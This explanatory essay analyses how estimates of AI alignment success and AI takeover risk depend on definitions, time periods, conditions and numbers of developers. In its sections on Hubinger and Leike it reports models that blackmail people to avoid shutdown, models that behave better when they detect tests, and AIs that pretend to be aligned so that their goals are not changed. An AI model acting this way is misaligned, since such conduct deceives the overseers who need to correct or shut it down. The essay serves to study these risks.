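If all three are true, the AI's values determine the whole future, and a small mistake in them ruins it.

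Carlsmith doesn't take any of the premises for granted. He doubts the first because he thinks that limiting an AI's options probably helps, and that rules like "don't lie" can probably play an important part in its motivation. Neither has to be enough on its own. An AI with a slight inclination to misbehave and very few opportunities may be safe, even if the same inclination would be dangerous in an AI with more freedom.

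On the second premise, he thinks people shouldn't give up on being able to correct a superintelligence or shut it down. His definition of solving the problem depends on something close to this ability, because he wants superintelligent AIs that will help keep their successors safe. If every superintelligence resisted correction, people could hardly rely on that help. The second premise therefore threatens his position most, and he argues less against it than against the third.

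Carlsmith finds the extreme version of the third premise very counterintuitive. It seems to imply that any powerful optimization leads to doom unless it follows the exact values you have now. By that standard, you couldn't trust even yourself ten years from now. He admits he doesn't know what the correct moderate version is.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, imagined choosing between the CEV of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, and that of a median human. He thought it would be a close call and that he would probably choose Claude's. If the extreme version of value fragility were true, both would probably lead to a worthless future, and there would be little reason to prefer one over the other.

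The argument needs all three premises. If people can correct the AI, they can fix its mistaken values, and if they can contain it, those values do limited damage. If roughly correct values are good enough, even an AI that nobody can contain or correct could produce a good future. Suppose each premise is 70% likely to be true. The chance that all three are true is about 34% if they are independent, and otherwise can be anywhere from 10% to 70% (the Fréchet bounds). The premises are probably correlated, since an AI that can evade every restriction can presumably evade attempts to correct it.

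A defender of complete alignment could also reply that even an obedient superintelligence would influence people through its advice, and that they might gradually come to want whatever its values led it to recommend. Carlsmith accepts part of this, expecting that people may soon find it hard to understand the choices AI systems make for them and will be tempted to leave more and more to the AI. But he wants them to keep trying to understand their situation, and to take advice from AI systems without giving up decision-making altogether. He also notes that people who make the value fragility argument generally recommend starting with an AI that accepts correction or carries out one limited task, rather than aiming for complete alignment first.

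### Two lower bars

Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about alignment, said in "AGI Ruin" (2022) that he would accept an AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, as long as it could carry out one task powerful enough to stop anyone else from destroying the world with AI. It wouldn't need to share human values exactly, and nobody would have to prove that it was safe. He was pessimistic because he didn't think anyone knew how to achieve even that.

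Three years later, he and his co-authors took a similar position in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). They expect human extinction if superintelligence is built with anything like researchers' current understanding or methods. Extinction would be a failure even by a low standard, so a high standard for success can't explain this prediction.

Yudkowsky's bar is a standard for an acceptable plan, and meeting it wouldn't guarantee a good result. An AI that meets it could still have almost a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that people will build such an AI, the chance that they build it and it doesn't kill more than a billion people could be anything from about 10% to 20%.

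Holden Karnofsky used a different low bar for success in "Success without dignity" (2023). The title alludes to Yudkowsky's suggestion that humanity's best remaining aim might be to die with dignity. Karnofsky argued that people had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. In his scenario, fairly simple methods are good enough for the first roughly human-level AI systems, and people use those systems to help with the more difficult ones that follow. He set aside other dangers from AI, so his definition of success is close to Carlsmith's Safety.

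Karnofsky and Yudkowsky still disagree when their views are put in Carlsmith's terms. Neither requires complete alignment, and both are concerned with whether people survive and stay in control. Karnofsky thought modest effort and some luck might be enough, while Yudkowsky thought nobody had a workable approach.

### "More than 10%" and "no plan"

In September 2026 Hubinger, by then the head of Anthropic's alignment science team, replied to a colleague who had resigned in alarm. In his post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He also wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was "not clearly on track to".

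The two statements can seem inconsistent. A 10% chance of extinction sounds too low if the company has no plan for a problem that could kill everyone. And if the chance is only a little above 10%, the remaining 90% or so can look like a high chance of solving the problem.

The following invented assignment of probabilities shows how one person could believe both:

| Situation in ten years | Slips out of 100 |
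|---|---|
| Nobody has built superintelligent agents | 40 |
| The agents exist, but people can use them safely only for limited tasks | 10 |
| People have solved alignment in Carlsmith's sense | 25 |
| People have lost control, and some humans are alive | 10 |
| People have lost control, and all humans are dead | 15 |

Someone with these beliefs would put the chance of extinction at 15%, which is above 10%. People survive on the other 85 slips, but alignment is solved on only 25 of them. The remaining 60 include 10 on which people have lost control. "No plan yet" is compatible with every row because it describes September 2026, and on the 25 slips with a solution, somebody finds it later.

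Hubinger's figure is also only a lower limit, so it is consistent with both 11% and 60%. It doesn't show that he had become more optimistic since 2022, when he gave existential catastrophe an 80% chance, of which only about 20 percentage points were for extinction.

According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, he described the risk from existing models as low and was worried about future systems that could improve themselves. He wrote that this process was "happening faster than we thought", the British radio station Gaydio reported.

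News coverage changed some of these details. Axios reported in a second article that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence "under human control", which is a different goal from solving alignment. A company could control an agent by locking it up and hardly using it, which Carlsmith would call handling the problem. A completely aligned AI might be safe without being under anyone's control. The time windows also differed, since Jacob Coxon, the colleague who resigned, wrote that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", or around 2030, while Hubinger's ten years run to 2036.

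At least one reader did disagree with Hubinger about the same outcome. The AI newsletter Interconnects praised him for being clear that he meant the death of all humans, but considered complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. It gave no number, but that judgment is hard to reconcile with a probability of more than 10% in a single decade.

### Which systems look aligned

Jan Leike, who then led Anthropic's alignment science team, was more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026 with the subtitle "But it increasingly looks solvable". He cited tests in which an AI "auditor" tried to provoke bad behavior from Anthropic's models in invented situations, such as an imminent shutdown that the model could prevent only by harming people. A second AI judged the results. On this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was much better aligned than the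 models Anthropic had released six months earlier. Some fairly simple additions to the training had also nearly eliminated one kind of misbehavior, in which models acting on their own did things like blackmail people to avoid being shut down.

Leike called the measure very imperfect. A model might behave well because it realizes someone is testing it, and his team found some signs of this. They removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 more suspicious of tests, and the finished model was less suspicious and less misaligned. Leike concluded that awareness of testing explained only a small part of the improvement, though he couldn't say the same for other companies' models.

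He didn't claim that the methods would work on superintelligence. He wrote that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what the models produced. Once models do things that people can't understand, many of those methods will no longer work in the same way. He called this the hard problem of alignment and said it was unsolved.

Leike's optimism depends on a less demanding goal than aligning superintelligence directly. He argued that researchers need only build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust even more than themselves to do it well. If humans could eventually work out how to align superintelligence, he reasoned, so could this AI. The argument doesn't establish that humans could, or that the AI would have enough time. In Carlsmith's terms, building such an AI is an earlier milestone than solving the problem,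 and people could reach it while still avoiding superintelligent agents altogether.

Hubinger's November 2025 essay has a much gloomier title than Leike's but makes many of the same points. He too thought that most current models were pretty well aligned, and that nobody had yet had to oversee a system too clever for people to check. He used a scale of difficulty from the Anthropic researcher Chris Olah, which runs from trivial, through building a steam engine and the Apollo program, to solving P versus NP, an open problem in mathematics. If alignment only requires training away faults that people can easily detect, it is at the steam-engine level or below, and Hubinger didn't expect people to fail at it. But he thought it could well be as hard as Apollo, and that the evidence so far did little to rule that out.

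He also listed three ways in which training might produce a misaligned AI, with the probabilities of catastrophe he had given in early 2024:

- The AI becomes misaligned just from learning to predict huge amounts of text: 5–10%, which he had since lowered to 1–5%.
- Later training brings out a misaligned character from among the many that the AI can imitate: 10–15%.
- Training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, rewards an AI for gathering resources and power. It develops goals of its own and pretends to be aligned so that nobody changes them: 20–25%.

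By Boole's inequalities, the 2024 estimates imply that the chance of at least one of these proving catastrophic is between 20% and 50%. They don't set an upper limit on Hubinger's estimate of overall risk, because they leave out the separate problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. They also concern catastrophe in general, so they aren't a breakdown of his later estimate of the chance that all humans die.

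Hubinger called using AI to do alignment research "a very good plan", and ten months later he said that Anthropic had no plan. Both statements can be true, because a plan to build a researcher is not yet a plan to solve the problem the researcher will work on. He also doubted that people could leave the hard parts to AI. They might have to solve some of them to make the AI researcher trustworthy, and a race between companies might not leave it enough time. Leike was more confident because he expected people to be able to read and understand the work of a human-level AI. A commenter under his essay objected that copies of one model would tend to make the same subtle mistakes, so nobody would be in a position to notice them. Human science partly avoids this because different groups make different mistakes and criticize each other.

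### From solvable to solved

The chance that a problem is solvable is also higher than the chance that people will solve it. Someone who thinks alignment is 90% likely to be solvable in time, and that people have a 50% chance of solving it if it is, would estimate a 45% chance of success. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* collects several opinions on whether people will solve alignment if it is solvable. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but won't happen without regulation. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organization Redwood Research, has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

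In *Paul Christiano*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports from an interview that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The overall chance could still be above 50%. If there were three approaches with a 40% chance each, the chance that at least one would work could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. AI systems might also find a new approach, which Patel describes as the main hope.

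One estimate in the Transformer article separates survival from progress on alignment unusually clearly. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a program director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming alignment research made no further progress. Christiano sounded far more worried in September. According to Axios, he wrote that he expected a permanent loss of control if people built superintelligence without more robust alignment.

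The two statements are about different outcomes under different conditions, so one person could believe both, but only with certain further beliefs. Suppose alignment research stops, there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence anyway, and superintelligence would lead to a loss of control 80% of the time. The chance of losing control is then 40%. For the chance of extinction to stay at 6%, no more than 15% of those losses of control could kill everyone. Someone who thought half of them would kill everyone would have to put the chance of extinction at 20% or more, and would really disagree with Dalrymple.

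## Success by a date, before superintelligence, or permanently

Dalrymple and Christiano attached different conditions to their estimates. People also choose different time periods, and this can change a number just as much. At least four events count as "success" over time:

- *No catastrophe by a date*: nothing disastrous has happened by the deadline, whether or not anyone has solved alignment.
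- *Alignment solved by a date*: someone has found a solution by the deadline, even if superintelligence came first.
- *Alignment solved in time*: the solution comes before superintelligence, in whatever year that happens.
- *Permanent safety*: people never lose control of AI.

A later deadline makes it less likely that people will reach it without a catastrophe, but more likely that they will have solved alignment by then. If the deadline is next week, someone can be almost certain that neither a catastrophe nor a solution will come before it.

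### Converting between time periods

If the risk of catastrophe is r each year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for n years is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the risk over the whole period is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Risk per year | Over 3 years | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 99.997% | almost exactly 100% |

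A 10% risk per year comes to about 65% over ten years, not 100%, because each year's risk applies only to the futures that have avoided catastrophe until then. A 10% risk over ten years is only about 1% a year, so two people who both say "10%" can mean annual risks that differ about tenfold.

These conversions assume that the risk stays the same from year to year, which is doubtful for AI. The risk is presumably low while AI systems are too weak to take over, and higher around the time superintelligence arrives. People disagree about how the risk changes after that.

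Estimates for different periods can also be compared without assuming that the risk stays constant. If someone gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in the next year and 50% in the next three, with the same outcome and conditions, then 90 of 100 possible futures get through the first year, and 40 of those 90 end in catastrophe during the following two. The risk for those two years, given a safe first year, is 40/90, or about 44%.

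### Christiano's estimates of November 2026

Christiano gave several new estimates in November 2026, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and then on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Constantin (*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026) noted that Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen.

Under Christiano's definition of a takeover, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or shortly afterward, but his definition doesn't require any deaths.

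| Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 1 year | None stated | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| Takeover | 1 year | Developers go full speed ahead, without precautions that would slow them much | "Significantly more than" 10% |
| Superintelligence | 1 year | No slowing down | About 1 in 3 |
| Takeover | 3 years | Development continues as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |

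The one-year estimates come from the transcript Patel published, and Wells reports the coin flip from the opening lecture. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) makes the coin flip conditional on AI labs failing to take proactive steps. This differs slightly from Christiano's view. He hoped the true risk was lower because governments might abruptly slow AI development, which they could do even if the labs did nothing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes the view as a 50% chance of disaster if people press ahead as fast as they can, but omits the three-year timeframe.

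The 10% allows for the possibility that people slow down, but the coin flip assumes they don't, so the coin flip can be higher than the 27% that a constant 10% a year gives over three years. The coin flip should be compared with his full-speed estimate for one year, which was "significantly more than" 10%. If that meant 20%, the risk over the following two years would be 30/80, or 37.5%, which is about 21% a year. His full-speed estimates are therefore consistent with a fairly steady risk, but also with a risk that is lower at first and higher later. He did say that much of the three-year risk lay beyond the next six to twelve months.

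Dividing the 10% by the one in three also doesn't show that superintelligence would have a 30% chance of taking over, because only the one in three assumes no slowing. Using the full-speed estimate instead of the 10% gives a result above 30%, provided that only a superintelligence could take over within the year. That result still leaves out takeovers after the year ends, such as one in the fourteenth month by a superintelligence that arrived in the eleventh.

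Christiano's 50% chance of a takeover within three years assumes that development continues at full speed, and he gave no percentage that allowed for a slowdown. Suppose there is a 60% chance that development continues at full speed, and a slowdown would reduce the three-year risk to 20%. The overall risk would then be 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%. These inputs are invented, but comparing the 50% with the 22% he gave in 2023 requires a calculation like this, because the 22% was an overall estimate of takeover risk.

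The overall three-year risk could be 22% or lower only if the chance of full speed were 44% or less. Christiano also said that the risk "remains exceptionally high" even if governments intervene. So he has very probably become more worried since 2023, although the coin-flip estimate alone doesn't prove it.

His most widely repeated remark was that, for most people in the audience, an AI accident was the most likely reason they would die. The headline of Gibbs (2026) is *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, and the subtitle of Wells's article is "AI will probably kill most of us". But the most likely cause of death can have a probability below 50%. If someone has a 30% chance of dying from an AI accident, 25% from heart disease, 25% from cancer and 20% from anything else, AI is the most likely cause, but they will probably die of something else. The remark also covers the rest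 of people's lives, so it can't be compared directly with a three-year estimate.

### Solved in time

Whether researchers solve alignment before superintelligence depends on when each happens. Suppose a solution takes ten years on average and superintelligence takes three. Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year would correspond to a slightly shorter average of about two and a half years.

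Suppose also that the two waiting times are independent and that each follows an exponential distribution, so an event that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of happening in the next month however long people have already waited. If the average wait is m years, the chance that the event happens within t years is 1 − e^(−t/m).

- The chance that alignment is solved within four years is 1 − e^(−4/10), or 33%.
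- The chance that it is solved before superintelligence is (1/10) / (1/10 + 1/3) = 3/13, or 23%. The fractions are the rates at which the two events happen, so out of 13 futures, the solution comes first in 3 and superintelligence in 10.
- The chance that it is solved eventually is 100%, if research can continue whatever happens.

The 33% and the 23% overlap only partly. Out of 100 futures:

| | Solved before superintelligence | Solved after superintelligence |
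|---|---|---|
| Solved within four years | 19 | 14 |
| Solved later | 4 | 63 |

In 14 of these futures, researchers meet the four-year deadline, but superintelligence arrives first. In another 4, they miss the deadline but still finish before superintelligence arrives.

This difference matters when people judge plans to speed up alignment research with AI. If AI makes both alignment research and the development of superintelligence twice as fast, the average waits fall to 5 years and 1.5 years. The chance of a solution within four years rises from 33% to 55%, but the chance of finding one before superintelligence stays at 23%. If development instead slows so that superintelligence takes six years on average, and alignment research continues at its old speed, the chance of a solution within four years is still 33%, but the chance of finding one before superintelligence rises to 37.5%.

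Changing the assumptions gives quite different results:

- **Very early solutions.** An exponential distribution allows for a solution next month. If the work always takes exactly ten years, the chance of finishing before superintelligence falls from 23% to under 4%.
- **Time to apply the solution.** If developers need a year to put it into practice, they have one ready before superintelligence in 17% of futures.
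- **Whether the problem has a solution at all.** If there is a 20% chance that it doesn't, the 33%, 23% and 100% become 26%, 18% and 80%.
- **Independence.** If the same AI progress brings both superintelligence and the solution, the two dates will tend to move together.

The assumption that research can always continue is probably the least realistic. Suppose that if superintelligence arrives before a solution, there is a 50% chance of an immediate catastrophe that ends all research. The chance of a solution before superintelligence is still 23%, but the chance of one within four years falls to 26%, and the chance of ever finding one falls to 62%. The chance of getting through the four years without a catastrophe is 68%. Someone with the same beliefs throughout could give any of these four numbers as their "chance of success".

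Published dates for advanced AI also need careful reading, because they can assume that it will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do at least 90% of the useful tasks in people's non-physical jobs at no more than five times the cost. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If that did happen, their median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier.

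The experts' estimates imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The 50% figure for that date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they consider 80% likely, so the overall chance is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The overall chance by 2039 is 20%.

Christiano expects advanced AI much sooner than the panel does. He gives a one in three chance of superintelligence for a single year if development isn't slowed, which is higher than the panel's estimate of AGI for the whole period to 2039. A superintelligence would count as AGI if it was cheap enough and the panel recognized it. If he thought development had more than a 60% chance of continuing unslowed, his overall estimate for that year would also be above 20%.

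### Forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100

The best-known attempt to collect risk estimates for several dates from the same people is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-term geopolitical and economic questions. The other 89 were experts, about 30 of whom answered the AI questions as AI specialists. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, where they wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other.

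Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize. For questions beyond 2030, the institute instead rewarded people for correctly predicting what the other participants would say. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and its cut-off for extinction was a population below 5,000. These were the median estimates:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
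|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts and superforecasters disagree less about longer periods in relative terms, but more in percentage points. The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio falls to 37 for extinction by 2050 and 8 for extinction by 2100, while the gap grows from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points.

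The two groups also seem to expect the danger at different times. If the increase in estimated risk between two dates is spread evenly over the years, the experts' estimates imply a yearly extinction risk of about 0.05% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.04% after that. The superforecasters' yearly risk rises over the same periods, from 0.0015% to 0.007%. This calculation is rough because the median forecaster for 2050 may not be the median forecaster for 2100.

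A survey after the tournament supports the same conclusion. Superforecasters and experts estimated the chance of extinction if AGI had arrived by 2070. Extending the date from 2100 to 2200 tripled the median superforecaster's estimate, from 1% to 3%, but raised the experts' only from 6% to 7%.

Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of the risk, which may be evidence that the lower estimates are better. But the superforecasters did well mainly because they could predict each other, and Hadshar notes that they are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

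All these estimates date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months more than other groups did. This weakens the case for the superforecasters' lower estimates where they depend on AI progressing slowly, but affects the case less where they depend on people being hard to kill.

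The Forecasting Research Institute asked a newer panel of experts similar questions in May and June 2026. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their median estimates of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10% of people within five years: 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The 2030 figure is close to the 0.35% from 2022. But if both groups meant the end of 2030, the 2022 estimate covered about eight years and the 2026 estimate about four and a half, so the yearly risk was roughly 50% higher in the newer one. The estimates for 2050 and 2100 fell by more than half. The panels had different members, so these differences don't show that anyone changed their mind.

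The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives the same experts' estimates under slow and rapid AI progress. Under slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and the median risk estimates are 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Under rapid progress, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, and the median estimates are 1%, 5% and 10%. The estimated risk is thus about twelve times higher under rapid progress by 2030, but only five times higher by 2050 and 2100.

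Like the median expert's 1%, Christiano's estimate of about a 50% chance of takeover in the three years to November 2029 assumes fast development. The two estimates are for different outcomes, so someone could accept both, but only by believing that such a takeover would have at most about a 2% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, so he and the median expert almost certainly disagree.

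The institute now collects forecasts from AI models too. In September 2026, the median forecast from four leading models was a 0.01% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe within 12 months and a 0.47% chance by the end of 2030. Multiplying the one-year figure to cover the whole period would give only about 0.04%, because the forecasts imply that the average yearly risk is about 14 times as high after the first 12 months.

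### One century or ten

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a smaller study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, compared answers for this century with answers for the next thousand years. It brought together 11 people skeptical about the danger from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about it. Over eight weeks in the spring of 2023, they read, wrote and argued. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

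The study's main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The skeptics ended with a median of 0.12% and the concerned group with 20%, more than 160 times as high. But when the researchers asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, the medians were 30% and 40%.

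The thousand-year question covered a longer period and also more outcomes. It added the loss of half the human population because of misaligned AI, and human well-being falling below 4 out of 10 because of AI. An outcome that leaves billions of people alive but miserable would count in this question but not in the first. We therefore can't tell from the headline numbers how much of the agreement comes from the longer period and how much from the broader definition.

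If the yearly risk never changed, the skeptics' 0.12% by 2100 would become about 1.5% over a thousand years, far below their 30%. They must expect the yearly risk to rise after 2100, or think the milder disasters are much more likely than extinction or collapse, or both. The concerned group's 20% would become about 94%, far above their 40%, even though the 40% covers more outcomes. They must expect the risk to fall sharply if humanity gets through this century.

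Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. But they differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. A deadline of 2100 therefore falls after most of the danger the concerned group expects, but centuries before the skeptics expect AI to replace humans in that role. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the long gap the skeptics expect between powerful AI and AI in charge as a question for further research.

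The participants said they had little confidence in predictions about the distant future, so their agreement about the next thousand years may not mean much. Their estimates of 30% and 40% may partly reflect that nobody knows. The dates are still useful because they show that some skeptics expect AI to become dominant and mainly dispute how soon.

### Safety that lasts forever

Carlsmith also divides his goal of Safety into near-term safety, which means avoiding a loss of control in the period ahead, and permanent safety, which means avoiding it for good. His definition of solving the alignment problem requires only near-term safety.

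Permanent safety is much harder if each new generation of AI brings a new risk. If each generation has a 95% chance of being safe, the chance that ten in a row are safe is 60%, and for a hundred in a row it is 0.6%. Carlsmith's plan relies on these chances improving, with each safe generation helping to make the next one safer.

The total risk of catastrophe depends heavily on how quickly the yearly risk falls. If the risk is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total is only about 19%, even over an unlimited time. If it instead falls to a half of 10% in the second year, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth, and so on, catastrophe is eventually certain, although the total risk is still only 53% after a thousand years.

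The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is among the best-known pessimists about permanent safety. Lists of p(doom) estimates commonly put his at 99.9% or higher. When Lex Fridman asked him in 2024 how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy human civilization, Yampolskiy asked over what time frame, and Fridman suggested a hundred years. Yampolskiy then compared controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considered as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He said developers might do well with the next few models, but the systems would keep improving and changing, and a single failure could be enough to destroy civilization.

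This argument rests largely on having to control superintelligence indefinitely. A constant risk of 6.7% a year compounds to 99.9% over a century, but to 50% over ten years and 19% over three. Someone could therefore share Yampolskiy's estimate for the century and still be less worried about the next year than Christiano, who thinks the risk is closer to 10% than 1%.

We learn very little from a near-certain forecast if the period has no end, because any danger with a constant yearly risk will eventually happen, however small the risk. The tournament's superforecasters gave natural causes a 0.0043% chance of making humanity extinct by 2100. At that rate, the chance of extinction would reach 99.9% after about 13 million years.

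Yampolskiy also has an argument that doesn't depend on the length of time. He thinks people can't reliably understand, predict or check a system far more intelligent than they are, so they may never have real control over it. If he is right, failure could come soon after superintelligence arrives. His concession about the next few models doesn't help decide whether he is right, since those models may not be superintelligent.

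His estimate also assumes that people build superintelligence, which he recommends against. Someone could see a 99.9% chance of disaster if people build it but only a 50% chance that they ever will, and so put the overall chance of disaster from superintelligence at about 50%.

Even with these allowances, Yampolskiy disagrees with the skeptics in the 2023 study. Suppose one person held both of the skeptics' median views, a 50% chance that AI replaces humans as the main force in the world by 2450 and a 30% chance of severe harm from AI within a thousand years. That person would expect AI to become dominant without causing any of the study's severe harms in at least 20 of 100 futures. The question the skeptics answered about dominance compared AI's power over humans with humans' power over other species. Yampolskiy would expect almost none of those futures to turn out well.

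## Success at the leading lab and success across every developer

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, so an estimate of success also has to make clear whose AI systems count. "Alignment is 90% likely to succeed" could mean three different things:

- *Success at the leader*: the first developer to build superintelligence builds a safe one.
- *Success everywhere*: every developer that builds superintelligence builds a safe one.
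- *Success overall*: enough developers build safe systems that no loss of control follows.

"Safe" here means that the AI doesn't go rogue. An owner who deliberately uses a safe AI to do harm is a separate problem.

Success at every developer includes success at the leading lab, so it can't be more likely than success at the leading lab alone. It also guarantees success overall. Success at the leading lab doesn't, because a rival's AI could take over a year after the leader builds a safe one. Success overall is also possible when the leading lab fails, since other developers' safe systems could stop the leader's AI if it went rogue.

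Carlsmith's definition of solving the alignment problem is closest to success at the leading lab, since a single developer can meet it. He points out that this developer may still be unable to prevent a disaster. A rogue AI might already have escaped, the developer might have too small a share of the world's power, or its safety methods might be too slow for an ongoing race. Some people call preventing such a disaster "stabilizing the situation" or "ending the acute risk period". Carlsmith leaves this step out of his definition, partly to keep his subject technical, and he finds some ways of achieving it frightening, such as extensive top-down control.

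### Five developers

Suppose five developers each have a 90% chance of building a safe superintelligence. If their results are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If they always succeed or fail together, it is 90%. The chance is lowest, at 50%, if no two of them ever fail together (the Fréchet lower bound).

The chance that every developer succeeds drops quickly as more join, to 35% with ten independent developers and 12% with twenty. For twenty to have a 90% chance of all succeeding, each would need a 99.5% chance.

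One unsafe superintelligence may not be enough to cause a loss of control, however. Suppose that if the first developer's AI is safe, it can neutralize the others' failures half the time. The other four all succeed 65.6% of the time, and the first developer's AI prevents disaster in half of the remaining 34.4%. The chance of success overall is then

0.9 × (0.656 + 0.344 × 0.5) = 75%

More generally, let d be the chance that a safe AI at the leader can neutralize whatever failures the others have. If d doesn't depend on how many of them fail,

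P(success overall) = d × P(success at the leader) + (1 − d) × P(success everywhere)

If d is 100%, only the leader matters. If d is zero, everyone has to succeed.

| How the five results are related | Success everywhere | Success overall if d is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No two developers ever fail together | 50% | 70% |
| Independent | 59% | 75% |
| All succeed or all fail | 90% | 90% |

The formula assumes that nobody can stop the leader's AI if it goes rogue, but some people might be more hopeful. If any three safe developers could contain the other two, the overall chance of success in the independent case would be 99%. Two people can therefore agree that each developer has a 90% chance of success and still disagree by tens of percentage points about how likely humanity is to keep control.

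### Why developers might succeed or fail together

Hubinger has argued that advanced AI systems will probably all be aligned to about the same degree. Training such a system costs far more than running a copy, so most organizations will pay to use an existing one. Those that build their own will tend to follow a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use their first advanced AI to help build the next, which may pass on the first system's alignment or faults. More reckless developers will eventually be able to build something similar, but Hubinger expected the best systems to be so far ahead by then that the newcomers' AI probably wouldn't threaten humanity's existence.

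If he is right, the bottom row of the table is the most realistic, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the first system. A commenter objected that developers might use the same algorithms but adapt them to different tasks with different data, which could change how well aligned the resulting systems are. The commenter also expected most systems to end up similarly aligned, but thought this would happen because people would work to make them so.

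Other pressures make developers' results more likely to differ. A company in a hurry may skip tests that its rival carries out. Secrecy can stop a company from warning others about a dangerous fault or sharing a fix. Karnofsky has recommended sharing safety methods widely while restricting information that would help reckless developers catch up, though he noted that some discoveries would both improve safety and help those developers. Even copies of the same model may come to behave differently, since anyone who can download a model can retrain it and may remove the safe behavior its developer trained into it.

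If five developers each have a 90% chance of producing a safe AI, using shared methods makes them more likely to succeed or fail together. This helps when a single unsafe AI is enough for disaster, because it raises the chance that all five succeed from 59% to as much as 90%. But when a single safe AI is enough to protect everyone, shared methods increase the risk of disaster, because five independent developers would almost certainly produce at least one safe AI, whereas five that always succeed or fail together have a 10% chance of producing none.

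### What safety costs

The alignment tax is the extra time, extra money or loss of capability that comes with making an AI safe. A low tax makes it more likely that success at the leading lab will spread to other developers. If the tax is close to zero, few developers have a reason to build an unsafe AI once they know how to avoid it. If the tax is high, a careful developer may fall behind one that skips the safety work.

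Carlsmith distinguishes two standards. *Fully competitive safety* means a developer can safely build AI up to the most powerful systems possible, as fast as even extremely reckless rivals. This requires the tax to be close to zero. *Adequately competitive safety* means the tax is low enough that no loss of control results, given the rivals that actually exist. The second standard is part of success overall, and Carlsmith thinks it is enough.

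Suppose the leader could build an unsafe superintelligence in 12 months, and its closest rival could do the same in 16. If safety adds 10% to the leader's time, it finishes a safe system after about 13 months and has nearly three months to prepare for the rival's unsafe one. If safety adds 50%, the leader finishes after 18 months, two months after the rival's unsafe system. The leader succeeds at alignment in both cases, but in the second it may be too late.

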